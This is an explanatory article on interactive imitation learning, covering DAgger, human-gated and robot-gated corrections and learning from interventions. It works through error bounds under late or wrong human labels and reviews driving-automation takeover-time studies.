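# How good are human corrections in situations an AI system has led people into?

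## Why training relies on people correcting a machine's own mistakes

Interactive imitation learning is a family of methods for training robots, vehicles and other automated systems by having a person correct them while they work. When the system's actions lead to some situation, the person either says what it should have done there or takes the controls and does it, and engineers retrain the system on the result. The methods need good corrections, but these are harder to give because the machine's actions produced the situation, often within seconds, and the person has to understand it before correcting it.

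### How small errors compound

A car might learn to drive round a track from recordings of a skilled driver. The driver kept near the middle, so the recordings contain almost no examples of a car close to the edge. On one bend, the car steers slightly too little and runs wide, into a position the recordings barely cover. Its next steering command is therefore likely to be worse, taking it to a position they cover even less. These growing errors put the car on the grass within a few seconds, even though the first was tiny.

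A policy is the rule an AI system uses to choose its next action from what it observes, and today it is usually a neural network. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy an expert. Engineers split the expert's recorded demonstrations into pairs of an observation and the action the expert took, then adjust the network until its action for each observation is close to the expert's. This method treats the pairs as independent of one another. Once the policy is in control, however, each action affects what it observes next, and the differences between the situations it meets and those the expert met start to matter.

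A policy's first mistake can have many causes. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, mentions networks too small to reproduce the expert's judgement, noisy sensors, delayed control signals, and demonstrators who themselves overshoot turns or hesitate. How many more mistakes follow depends on the length of the task. According to Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, a policy that errs with probability ε at each step in the situations the expert encounters can make as many as T²ε errors over a task of T steps. Suppose the policy errs once in a thousand steps and the task takes a hundred. If one error had no effect on the next, about one run in ten would contain a mistake, but the formula allows an average of ten mistakes per run. The bound grows with the square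 of T because a task twice as long has twice as many steps where a first mistake can happen and twice as much time for further mistakes to follow. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that with continuous actions, such as steering angles, errors can even grow exponentially with the length of the task in physical systems that are themselves stable.

Human correction is one remedy among several. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reduces the drift by changing how the policy predicts its actions and how the expert's data are collected, without anyone intervening during a run. Reinforcement learning replaces copying with trial and error. The system tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that lead to more reward over time more likely. Much of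 this work relies on a value function, which estimates the total reward still to come from a given situation if the system keeps its current policy. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, used one to train a robot that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso. They deducted one point for every time step and a large penalty for failure, so the value function in effect predicted the number of steps left until success, and a sudden fall in it marked a mistake. They still kept human corrections in the training data.

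### The DAgger loop

The standard way to reduce compounding error with a person's help is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced.

1. An expert performs the task, and engineers train a first policy on the recordings by behaviour cloning.
2. That policy performs the task itself, while the software stores every state it visits, a state being the situation at one time step.
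3. The expert labels each stored state with the action that would have been right there.
4. Engineers add these new pairs to all the earlier data.
5. They train a new policy on the whole collection and go back to step 2. After a set number of rounds they keep the policy that does best in validation.

After one round, the car's training data include the bend it took too wide and the steering that brings it back. Situations that a system reaches through its own actions are called on-policy states, and the simplest form of correction is a label for one of them. Ross and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the loop can limit the growth of errors so that it is proportional to the length of the task. The proof takes the expert's labels as given.

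It matters whether the expert is a person or a program. Ross and colleagues tested the method on two video games. In the racing game, the expert was a person steering with a joystick. In the platform game, it was a near-optimal planning program, which has no reaction time and does not tire. Santana notes that users of DAgger commonly assume an expert who always gives the same action for the same state. A planning program can meet that assumption, but a person watching a car go wide probably will not.

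DAgger also has a variant in which the expert controls the machine part of the time. At every time step, the machine randomly takes either the expert's action or the policy's, and the probability of taking the expert's shrinks from round to round. This is meant to keep a poor early policy from reaching states that a better one would never visit. Ross and colleagues found that the plain version, with the expert in control for the first round only, often performed best.

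### Giving the person the controls

In the plain version, the person turns a wheel or moves a joystick and the software records it as a label, but the car goes wherever the policy takes it. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that this spoils the labels. People steer by turning the wheel, seeing how the car responds and adjusting, which they can't do when their steering has no effect. The coin-toss variant is hardly better, because control keeps switching between person and policy, which the person experiences as lag. Kelly and colleagues compare the danger to a known problem in aviation, where a pilot trying to steady an aircraft repeatedly overcorrects and makes it oscillate. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, also blame the missing feedback for delayed responses followed by overcorrection.

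Labelling afterwards avoids the time pressure, but it suits some machines better than others. For a car or a drone, a person can replay the recording and supply the right steering with a wheel or joystick. In *RoboCopilot*, Wu, Shentu and colleagues (2025) worked with a two-armed mobile robot with 20 degrees of freedom and saw no obvious way to do this for arms that handle objects.

Kelly and colleagues' answer was human-gated training, in which the policy drives while a human supervisor watches. When the supervisor judges that the car has entered an unsafe region, they take sole control, steer it back to safety, and return control to the policy. The software adds only these stretches of human driving to the training data. In the formula for this scheme, a gate g multiplies the human's action and 1 − g multiplies the policy's, and g switches from 0 to 1 when the state leaves the set that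 the supervisor considers safe. The formula has no term for reaction time, so the supervisor in it takes over at the same step at which the danger begins. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the method is unsuitable where the expert "cannot quickly identify and react to unsafe situations".

The scheme has since become common in robotics. Wu and colleagues use it, as do Amin and colleagues, and *DeMaVLA* (2026) applies it to a robot that folds clothes. *DeMaVLA* also treats the frequency of takeovers as a sign of whether the robot needs more teaching. That is sensible as long as the supervisor stays equally watchful, because takeovers become less frequent both when the robot improves and when the supervisor starts to miss mistakes.

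Human gating takes a lot of attention because it ties one person to one machine. In robot-gated training, software decides when a person takes over. *SimPT* (2026) gives the example of ThriftyDAgger, which requests help when a situation looks novel or risky, within a fixed budget of interventions. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) uses a separate model that estimates from moment to moment how far the task has progressed. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) triggers a takeover when the forces on the robot differ from the predicted ones, so that one expert can supervise several robots. But a supervisor of several robots may know little about the one that has just requested help, and Spencer and colleagues warn that people find sporadic real-time requests more burdensome than uninterrupted control.

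### Three decisions in one correction

In a takeover, the supervisor has to decide when to start, what to do, and when to hand back control. Each of these decisions can go wrong in a different way.

A supervisor can take over too late or not at all. If the supervisor of the track car waits until it is on the grass, the recording shows the policy how to get off the grass but not how to take the bend where the trouble started. A delay does more harm when the training method also learns from the supervisor's inaction. Spencer and colleagues treat the driving before a takeover as good enough, except for the last stretch, which they count as bad. If the supervisor's delay is longer than that stretch, some of the bad driving is labeled as good.

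The corrective action itself can be wrong, as when the supervisor steers towards the hazard, or excessive, as when they turn the wheel so hard that the car veers across the track. Training methods often cannot detect either error. Amin and colleagues label every action in a human correction as good, regardless of how their value function rates it, and say that this is reasonable "if we assume that human experts always provide good corrective actions". Later in the paper they question that assumption, because intervening is disruptive and even expert operators cannot guarantee consistent quality. They conclude that corrections are useful for fixing large mistakes but fall short of the ideal supervision that the theory assumes. Their robots still improved considerably, but the training also used rewards and the robots' unaided attempts, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the corrections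 alone.

If the supervisor hands back control too early, the car is still pointing at the verge, and the policy is back in the situation where it failed. Handing back too late causes a less obvious problem. The supervisor drives safely, but *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) points out that long stretches of expert control may carry the system far from the states its own policy would reach. The data then become more like ordinary demonstrations, which DAgger was supposed to supplement. The same paper acknowledges that human-gated methods still tend to show strong results.

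A supervisor who labels without taking control only has to decide what to do. Robot gating also spares the person from deciding when to step in, but the robot can make that decision badly. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) observes that such methods are only as effective as the estimates behind their thresholds.

### Why the evidence starts with driving

All three decisions depend on what human-factors researchers call situation awareness. The usual definition, by the engineer Mica Endsley, has three parts: perceiving one's surroundings, understanding what they mean, and predicting what will happen next. In the track car, a person must see that the verge is close, realise that the tyres are losing grip, and foresee that the car will leave the track within a second or so. A person can manage only the first part, and then knows that something is wrong but not what to do.

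People who have handed a task to a machine may lose some of this awareness. In *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) set out definitions agreed among researchers and carmakers from Europe, North America and Japan. A driver who controls the car and monitors the situation is in the loop. One who has given up control but still monitors is on the loop. A driver who isn't monitoring is out of the loop, even if they are holding the wheel. Merat and colleagues regard these states as points on a continuum. They also insist on separating a driver's state from its consequences, so experiments have to establish whether drivers who are out of the loop take over badly.

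SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) grades automation from level 0 to level 5, and the level determines how much a driver has to follow. At level 2 the system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road throughout and step in unprompted. At level 3 the system does all the driving, and the driver need only be available to take over when it issues a takeover request. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, assigns drivers these roles, but drivers don't necessarily keep to them. The two levels correspond fairly closely to the two kinds of training, with a level 2 driver in the position of a human-gated supervisor and a level 3 driver in that of a robot-gated one.

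Driving is also the best-measured case of a person taking over a situation from a machine. A simulator can put many drivers into the same emergency at the same speed. Researchers can then record the takeover time, which runs from the takeover request or the appearance of the hazard to the driver's first braking, steering or other control input. According to Merat and colleagues, such studies also measure when the driver's hands return to the wheel, how hard and in which direction the driver steers, where the driver looks, and whether the car hits anything. Together these measures cover the start of a correction and much of its content. They provide less information about how drivers return control to the car, because a driver in a typical takeover experiment has no reason to do so quickly.

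Two differences limit how far the driving results apply to training. First, many of the test drivers were allowed to look away from the road, because the experiments imitated level 3, where designers intend the driver to be out of the loop. A robot operator in human-gated training is supposed to watch the whole time, so the driving experiments may overstate that operator's delays. They are probably closer to the situation of someone who looks after several robots and waits for a call. Second, few of the test drivers were trained operators, whereas Amin and colleagues used expert ones, and Merat and colleagues cite findings that people with long experience and a good understanding of a system detect disturbances faster. However, nearly every test driver had years of practice at steering and braking, while a new operator of a two-armed robot has no comparable experience.

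## What late or wrong corrections do to the learning guarantees

The mathematical case for training on corrections compares the upper limits on how badly a policy can do when trained by behaviour cloning and by DAgger. DAgger's limit is usually much lower, but its proof assumes every label is correct, and a small share of wrong labels can eliminate this advantage.

### The two bounds

Ross and colleagues give each time step a penalty between 0 and 1 and ask how much larger a policy's total penalty over T steps will be than the expert's. For behaviour cloning, this extra penalty is at most T²ε, the same limit that applies to its errors, where ε is how often the policy departs from the expert in the situations the expert reaches. The limit can't be lowered for all tasks, because in some of them a cloned policy's extra penalty is that large.

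The second bound applies to a policy whose ε is measured on the states the policy itself reaches. It also uses u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert controls every later step. The extra cost is then at most uTε. To prove this, Ross and colleagues start with a run controlled entirely by the expert and hand it over to the policy one step at a time, first step 1, then steps 1 and 2, and so on. Each additional step changes the cost only if the policy and the expert disagree there, and then by at most u. They disagree on average at a fraction ε of the T steps, so the total is at most uTε.

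The size of the improvement depends on u. If an expert can bring a badly steered car back to the middle of the track within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows only in proportion to T. If a single wrong action ruins the rest of the task, as when a robot drops a glass, u can be as large as T, and the second bound is no better than the first.

DAgger tries to find a policy with a low error rate ε in the states it leads to itself. Ross and colleagues proved that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of DAgger's policies satisfies the bound to within a constant. In this proof, ε is the error rate of the policy that best fits the labels from all the rounds, and nothing ensures that this rate is low. *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm* (2018) mentions a later proof that DAgger may never settle on a policy with a low error.

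When the labels are clean, training on states the learner has reached can help a lot in practice. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026), where the teacher was a program, a learner trained on 26,373 labels from the teacher's own runs succeeded in 66.7% of test scenes. The success rate was 87.8% with the same number of labels for states the learner had reached. Using more than four times as many labels from the teacher's runs raised the rate only to 78.8%.

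### A small share of wrong labels

The ε in DAgger's bound measures how often the policy disagrees with the labels it received in on-policy states, so it doesn't account for errors in the labels themselves. If the label is wrong in a fraction η of those states, the policy's true error rate is at most ε + η by the triangle inequality, because the policy can choose a wrong action only where it disagrees with the label or the label is wrong. The bound then becomes uT(ε + η).

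Take a task of 50 steps with ε = 0.002 and u = 5. The bound for behaviour cloning is 50² × 0.002 = 5. DAgger's is 5 × 50 × 0.002 = 0.5 with perfect labels, and 0.5 + 250η with imperfect ones. The two meet at η = 0.018, so fewer than two wrong labels in a hundred cancel a tenfold advantage. In general they meet at η = ε(T/u − 1), which makes the result sensitive to how costly a single mistake is:

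| Cost of one deviation (u) | DAgger's bound with perfect labels | Share of wrong labels that raises it to cloning's bound of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 9.8% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.8% |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.3% |

These numbers are illustrative. Both bounds are worst cases, and a policy can do far better than its bound, so a DAgger policy with 2% wrong labels need not be worse than a cloned one. The example also uses the same ε for both methods, although ε is measured in different states for each, and it assumes that the demonstrations contain no errors.

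Demonstrations may contain fewer errors than corrections. In *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) point out that human drivers know what to do when driving themselves or in a familiar situation, but may well be unsure in an emergency they have rarely met. A learner's mistakes can lead to such situations. DAgger's bounds are meaningful only if the expert is confident in every state the learner might reach, which Sekhari and colleagues consider too much to ask. Their own method requires confidence only in the states an ideal policy would visit.

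But humans also make errors in demonstrations, and these can do even more damage. Sekhari and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the number of noisy demonstrations a learner needs doubles with every step added to the task. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, give a more detailed formula for an expert who makes random errors with a fixed probability at each step. For the hardest 50-step tasks, errors at 5% of steps multiply the number of demonstrations required by about 14, and errors at 20% multiply it by more than 100,000. If the learner can instead ask the same noisy expert about states the learner itself reaches, 20% noise multiplies the requirement by only about 1.6, although it then also grows with the square of the task's length. In an experiment on adding 31 numbers modulo 7, Sriraman and colleagues corrupted the teacher's actions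 with probability 0.2, and on-policy training clearly beat cloning.

Other recent theory favours cloning. Sriraman and colleagues cite a proof that cloning carries no penalty for long tasks if the demonstrations are error-free, the loss function is suitable and the network can represent the expert's behaviour exactly. The T² penalty is therefore not inevitable, though *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) still cites the improvement from quadratic to linear as DAgger's advantage. So the break-even point of 1.8% could move in either direction, depending on how much worse people's labels are in the learner's states than in their own.

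### Random and systematic errors

The bound counts all wrong labels alike, but consistent errors do much more harm than scattered ones. Suppose the right steering angle at some point on the track is 10° to the left, and the supervisor's labels scatter evenly between 5° and 15°. Training that minimises squared error pulls the policy towards the average of the labels for similar situations, which is about 10° and becomes more accurate as labels accumulate. If the supervisor always turns 5° too far, the average is 15°, and more labels only make the policy reproduce the mistake more exactly.

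The bound is too pessimistic for random errors. A policy that always chose the right action would still disagree with a fraction η of the labels, so the bound would allow an extra cost of 2uTη when the actual extra cost was zero. The bound is realistic for systematic errors, because a policy that copies those labels perfectly has an ε of zero but still acts wrongly in a fraction η of its states.

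Sriraman and colleagues' results contain a similar distinction. When the learner does not know how the expert errs, the number of queries it needs depends on the error rate η and on ρ, the largest share of the errors that can fall on any one action. The learner can tolerate a high error rate if the errors scatter over many actions, but if they all fall on the same one, the guarantee breaks down at η = 0.5, where the wrong action is as common as the right one. However, their model applies the same error rate in every state. A supervisor who errs only on fast bends may have a low error rate overall, but the learner receives only wrong labels on those bends.

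Even random variation does not always average out. A peer reviewer of Spencer and colleagues' paper described an expert who passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. Each label is correct, but their average steers straight into the obstacle.

### Delay as a systematic error

Reaction time produces systematic errors because people respond after an event and hardly ever before it. It affects the two kinds of correction differently.

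When a supervisor labels continuously while the policy drives, the labels arrive late and are attached to the wrong states. The supervisor sees the start of a bend and turns the joystick, but the car is further along the road by the time the software records the movement. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, put the usual delay in people's feedback at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so the feedback arrived 6 to 24 actions late. They shifted it back by six actions, which corrects the quickest responses but leaves the slowest 18 actions late. If a car travels at 20 metres per second and its policy copies labels that are half a second late, it will turn into every bend 10 metres late.

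Delays matter less in slower tasks. In Ross and colleagues' racing game, the policy updated its steering only five times a second, so a delay of the same length would span one to four steps. Extra demonstration laps did not improve the policy, but after 15 rounds with about a thousand human labels each, the kart no longer fell off the track.

In human-gated training, the supervisor's driving supplies the labels, and each label belongs to the right state, but a delay leaves some states with no labels. Suppose a car starts to drift sideways at 0.5 metres per second, and the supervisor takes 2.72 seconds to respond, a typical mean in driving experiments. By then the car is 1.36 metres off its line. A car 1.8 metres wide in the centre of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so it crossed the lane marking about a second before the supervisor responded. Recording begins when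 the supervisor takes over, so it misses the slight steering that would have corrected a drift of 20 or 30 centimetres, and the original demonstrations are unlikely to contain many examples of it either. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) identifies this gap as the challenge that late takeovers pose for training.

In this case η can be zero, since every recorded label may be correct. The mistakes occur in states without labels, where training cannot measure them, so the policy can have very low error on its data while the car still drifts. Spencer and colleagues proved that a policy trained only on takeovers can copy recoveries almost perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding the need for them. In their counterexample, the policy first chooses between left and right. If it goes left, it gets into trouble, and the expert takes over and demonstrates the way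 out. The data contain that recovery but nothing about the first choice. A policy that always goes left and then copies the recovery has zero training error, but the expert has to rescue it on every run.

### Learning from silence

Spencer and colleagues designed Expert Intervention Learning to close this gap by also learning from the periods when the supervisor does nothing. Like Kelly and colleagues, they assume that the supervisor takes over as soon as the robot leaves an acceptable region, and not before. Here the region is the set of situation-action pairs that the supervisor considers good enough. Under this assumption, a takeover implies that the robot's driving was good enough until then.

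The method trains a function that gives every action in every situation a score, with lower scores being better, and the policy always chooses the action with the lowest score. Each run supplies three kinds of constraint:

- Where the robot drove without intervention, except just before a takeover, its actions must score no higher than a fixed threshold.
- In the last stretch before a takeover, the robot's actions must score above the threshold. Engineers can extend this to the first moments of the takeover, when the car is still in a bad position.
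- During the takeover, the supervisor's action must score lower than every alternative in the same situation.

Training penalises violations of these constraints and is repeated after each round on all the data so far. In the drift example, the second constraint would mark the drifting itself as bad, even though nobody demonstrated the right steering. As with DAgger, the guarantee is that, over enough rounds, at least one policy will violate the constraints in the states it reaches hardly more than the best single policy would. This holds even if the supervisor can only press a stop button. But the guarantee applies to the constraints as the software recorded them, just as DAgger's applies to the labels as given.

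Spencer and colleagues tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car and told the human expert to intervene as consistently as possible. On a sharp right turn, the car learned to avoid collisions from 311 steps of human driving. Training on takeovers alone needed only 223 steps, but the resulting policy weaved, with steering about 60% jerkier, which Spencer and colleagues attribute to data made up largely of abrupt recoveries. Behaviour cloning had not learned the turn after 1,680 steps. In simulation, they also varied how readily a programmed expert intervened. Stepping in too early kept the learner from making instructive mistakes and took more of the expert's effort, and stepping in too late taught the learner little.

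All of this assumes that supervisors approve of the driving whenever they don't intervene. The experiments counted the last 15 steps before a takeover as bad. If the drifting car makes ten decisions a second, the supervisor's delay of 2.72 seconds covers 27 of them. The first 12, during which the car moves about 60 centimetres sideways, therefore go into the data as good driving. If the supervisor is looking elsewhere and never responds, the whole drift is recorded as good driving. Training on takeovers alone would have discarded that stretch, whereas Expert Intervention Learning gives it the wrong label. These errors will be systematic if supervisors tend to overlook the same slow, undramatic mistakes. A longer window would mark more of the drift as bad, but also some good driving.

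According to Spencer and colleagues, a badly chosen window makes the method decline gradually to about the level of training on takeovers alone. That is reassuring about small timing errors by an attentive supervisor, but their human expert was watching closely, so the experiments do not cover inattention. Another peer reviewer of the conference paper, *Learning from Interventions*, doubted that real supervisors would take over as soon as the robot left the acceptable region, and observed that people cannot attend to a robot constantly. In that paper, Spencer and colleagues had announced a user study with less consistent experts, but the longer journal version instead added a simulated expert whose judgements differed between situations that looked alike. With this expert, both Expert Intervention Learning and training on takeovers alone improved quickly at first and then stopped improving,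 which Spencer and colleagues take as an indication of how a novice human might affect the results.

### Standards that change with the learner

DAgger's proof assumes that one fixed expert supplies all the labels, and Expert Intervention Learning assumes one fixed region of acceptable behaviour. Even an attentive supervisor's standards may shift. MacGlashan and colleagues tested the equivalent assumption for praise and blame. They asked people recruited online to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal as fast as possible without crossing certain cells, and to rate each step from −50 to 50. In the first two runs, some people saw the dog walk straight through the forbidden cells, some saw it avoid them by a roundabout route, and others saw it take the best route. In the third run, every dog took the roundabout route.

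Everyone saw the dog take the same first step from the same place in that run, but whether they praised or punished the step depended on what they had come to expect. People whose dog had been bad gave the step an average rating of +9.8, those whose dog had always gone that way gave it −18.3, and those whose dog had been perfect gave it −10.8.

MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the advantage function, the difference between the value of an action and the value of what the learner would normally do. Their worked example has three possible actions, worth, say, 0, 5 and 10. The middle action is an improvement of 5 and gets praise when the learner nearly always takes the worst action, but it is a loss of 5 and gets blame once the learner nearly always takes the best. The model explains this change of sign but not all of the ratings. A dog that had always taken the roundabout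 route was getting neither better nor worse, so its step should have received a rating near zero. These trainers probably also judged the step against the goal they had to teach.

An algorithm that treats feedback as a fixed rating of an action can fail when the feedback is relative to the learner's current behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues generated such feedback from the advantage function and gave it to TAMER, which treats each rating as a lasting measure of an action's worth. In 29% of its training runs, TAMER failed to reach the goal in any of 100 attempts. They also constructed a case on a real robot in which praise made TAMER abandon the praised behaviour, because the new reward was smaller than the earlier ones. Their own algorithm, which treats feedback as a comparison with current behaviour, learned five tasks on the same robot in under two minutes each, although the trainer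 was one of the researchers.

Unlike a rating, a label that gives the right steering angle need not depend on how well the car usually drives. A supervisor's decision to take over probably does depend on it, as the reviewer who questioned Spencer and colleagues' fixed region argued. A supervisor may let a wobble pass while the policy can barely stay on the road, then take over at the same wobble a week later, once the policy has improved. Because the data accumulate, they then include the wobble as good from the early rounds and as bad from the later ones. No single policy can match both labels, so the lowest achievable ε rises.

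Balakrishna, Thananjeyan and colleagues (2019), in *On-Policy Robot Imitation Learning from a Converging Supervisor*, analysed supervisors who change during training, such as a person still learning to operate the robot. They compared the learner with the best policy for the labels the supervisor would give at the end. In their guarantee, the changes add a term proportional to the average gap, in the learner's states, between the labels given during training and the final ones. If the supervisor's labels settle down, this average shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue. With only a few rounds, though, the early labels keep much of their weight, and Spencer and colleagues' model car had 24 rounds. The labels can also settle on wrong values. If a supervisor is half a second late in every round, the gap is zero and the learner converges on labels that are half a second late.

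## How quickly people take over: driving experiments

The 2.72-second delay that lets a drifting car cross its lane marking comes from experiments in which drivers take over from an automated car. It is the average of the experiments' average takeover times. People needed less than a second in some experiments and almost twenty seconds in one, depending largely on how much time they had and what they were doing beforehand.

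### From the request to the first input

Many later researchers timed takeovers the way Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) did in *“Take over!”*. Thirty-two employees of the carmaker BMW sat in a moving simulator that drove itself along a motorway at 120 km/h while they did a visually demanding task on a screen. Gold and colleagues had told them that the automation was flawless and needed no watching unless it alerted them. After about 14 minutes, the car ahead swerved aside, revealing an accident in their lane, and a tone and an icon signalled them to take over. Half the drivers had a time budget of 5 seconds before they would hit the crashed cars, and half had 7.

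Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) report in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* that these drivers looked away from the task after 0.5 seconds on average, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds, and looked in the mirrors after about 3. Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015) report in *What determines the take-over time?* that in a later experiment by Gold and Bengler, drivers first looked at the road after 0.7 seconds when they had 5 seconds to take over and after 0.9 seconds when they had 7.

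The last stage is the driver's first deliberate input, which Gold and colleagues defined as pressing the brake pedal at least 10% of the way or turning the steering wheel at least 2 degrees, because smaller movements only steady the car. With a 5-second time budget, drivers began to brake after 2.06 seconds on average and to steer after 2.27. With 7 seconds, these averages were 3.10 and 3.65 seconds. Drivers therefore looked in the mirror at about the same time as they made their first input, or later, although a safe lane change requires looking first.

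Many people go through these stages much more slowly. Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath (2017), in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, put 60 people in a simulator and measured how long it took for 90% of each group to complete each stage. In the most distracted group, which was playing Tetris on a tablet, 90% had looked at the road after 3 to 4 seconds, had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals after 6 to 7, and had switched off the automation after 7 to 8. It took 12 to 15 seconds for 90% to look at the mirror and the speedometer. Some drivers had not taken over after 10 seconds, when the automation stopped the car. About 90% of the drivers who only had to monitor the road had their hands on the wheel within 2.5 seconds, but even they reacted later than people who had been driving manually.

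When drivers' hands are free, most of the difference between fast and slow takeovers seems to come from perceiving and deciding. Zeeb and colleagues filmed where 89 drivers looked in the minute before an emergency takeover. The longest look away from the road averaged 44 seconds in one group and 9 in another. Both groups touched the wheel equally quickly (the average for all drivers was 1.14 seconds), but the first group began to brake after 2.31 seconds and the second after 1.63. Zeeb and colleagues conclude that reaching for the wheel is mostly a reflex, and that people take in the situation while they reach. If so, a robot operator whose hands are already on the controls may save less than the second or more that drivers spend reaching.

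### Combining 129 studies

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants, all of whom began with their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals. Braking, steering or pressing a button could count as taking over. The 520 mean or median takeover times from these studies averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which the car gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

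Each of the 520 values summarises the takeover times of all the participants in one experimental condition, so their standard deviation of 1.45 seconds measures variation between conditions, not between drivers. In the countdown experiment alone, the standard deviation between drivers was 9.3 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues analysed the data in three ways. First, they compared pairs of conditions within the same study, such as drivers with and without a tablet in their hands. Because only one thing differs within a pair, these comparisons can show cause and effect, but each drew on only 4 to 17 studies. Second, they looked for correlations across all the studies, which uses much more data but doesn't separate a factor's effect from the other differences between the experiments. Third, they fitted a statistical model to the same data, with a separate baseline for each study, to estimate the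 influence of each factor while holding the others constant.

The table shows the resulting changes in average takeover time, in seconds. The comparisons differ slightly between columns. In the first row, for example, the within-study figure compares long with short time budgets, while the other two figures compare low with high urgency. High urgency means that drivers had at most 8 seconds to a collision or were told to react as fast as possible.

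| Condition | Within studies | Across studies | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time or less urgency | +1.35 | +1.70 | +1.28 |
| Handheld device | +1.33 | +1.07 | +0.56 |
| Visual task | +0.29 | +0.40 | +0.20 |
| Request with a sound | −1.41 | +0.47 | −0.51 |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 | not analysed | not analysed |

The row for sound shows why one method would not have been enough. Within studies, drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster to a sound than to a purely visual request, and a vibration had the same effect, though each comparison comes from at most five studies. Across studies, however, takeover times were longer in conditions with a sound, probably because experiments on level 3 automation used sounds more often and also tended to give drivers more time and something else to do.

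All the methods show that a handheld device slows people down, with estimates ranging from about half a second to 1.33 seconds. Zhang and colleagues point to evidence that moving the arms from a device to the wheel takes longer than perceiving and processing the request. The findings of Zeeb and colleagues don't contradict this, because their drivers operated a screen with a knob on the console and had nothing to put down. Gold and colleagues gave half their drivers a handheld tablet and the other half a fixed screen. They found no significant difference, but they analysed only 28 drivers, which may have been too few to detect one.

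Takeover times also vary more when they are longer. Across 397 conditions, the correlation between the mean takeover time and its standard deviation was 0.82. In Gold and colleagues' experiment, the two extra seconds raised the average time to first braking by half, from 2.06 to 3.10 seconds, but almost doubled the standard deviation, from 0.34 to 0.66 seconds. This makes it harder to correct late labels with the common method of shifting them back by a fixed amount, which MacGlashan and colleagues used on people's feedback. The longer the average delay, the more labels will still miss the right moment after the shift.

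### Two later reviews

Liang, Calvert and van Lint reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025; journal version 2026). They list 23 factors that influence takeover time and conclude that no single figure fits all situations. They also describe Zhang and colleagues' 520 values as takeover "cases", which could wrongly suggest that each was a single takeover.

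Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis reviewed 51 studies of level 2 and level 3 automation, according to NRSO, their university's road-safety observatory. In the statistical model Sekadakis reports in *Safety Assessment and Behaviour Modelling of Take-Over Dynamics in Automated Driving*, each extra second of time budget lengthens the average takeover by 0.11 seconds, and level 3 automation adds 0.31 seconds compared with level 2.

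Both reviews support Zhang and colleagues' finding that people take over more slowly when they have more time. This confirmation is weaker than it may seem, because Liang and colleagues rely partly on Zhang and colleagues' analysis, and the Athens review probably includes many of the same experiments. Both reviews also found that researchers define takeover time inconsistently.

In the Athens model, urgent requests also lengthen takeovers by 2.32 seconds and heavier traffic shortens them, whereas Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for both. The model's estimates rest largely on differences between studies, so the apparent effect of urgency may come from something else the urgent experiments had in common. Zhang and colleagues' result for time budgets is more trustworthy because it also appears when researchers change the budget within a single experiment. Their result for traffic is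 less certain because few studies tested it directly.

### Ability and willingness

In an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite, Eriksson and Stanton found average takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds for time budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds. The increase seems to level off with longer budgets. In one experiment listed by Liang and colleagues, drivers took 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds with budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds. This leveling off may be why the Athens model gives such a small average effect per second. In another experiment on the list, drivers took practically the same time with a budget of 4 seconds as with 7.

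Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing how quickly drivers can respond from how quickly they see a reason to, a distinction Summala drew in a review of braking times in ordinary driving. Drivers with time to spare look in the mirrors and adjust their seating position before they take control. When an experiment required drivers to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign, they did so in 0.87 seconds on average. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, cite a finding that the median takeover time is 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer without time pressure than with it.

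The results for age fit this explanation. Older people have slower simple reactions, yet Zhang and colleagues found no consistent difference in takeover time across six studies that compared age groups, some of them with groups about 50 years apart in age. They suggest that older drivers may take over promptly out of caution, even when they don't have to, or may become less absorbed in other tasks.

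A longer takeover time can therefore be a good sign. Liang and colleagues report that drivers in Gold and colleagues' experiment took an average of 2.10 seconds to make their first input of either kind with the short budget and 2.89 seconds with the long one. Drivers with two extra seconds thus used 0.8 of them before acting and still had 1.2 seconds more for the manoeuvre. When Sekadakis tested a new display and warning system in a simulator, drivers noticed the request sooner but took longer to take over, and they came dangerously close to other vehicles less often.

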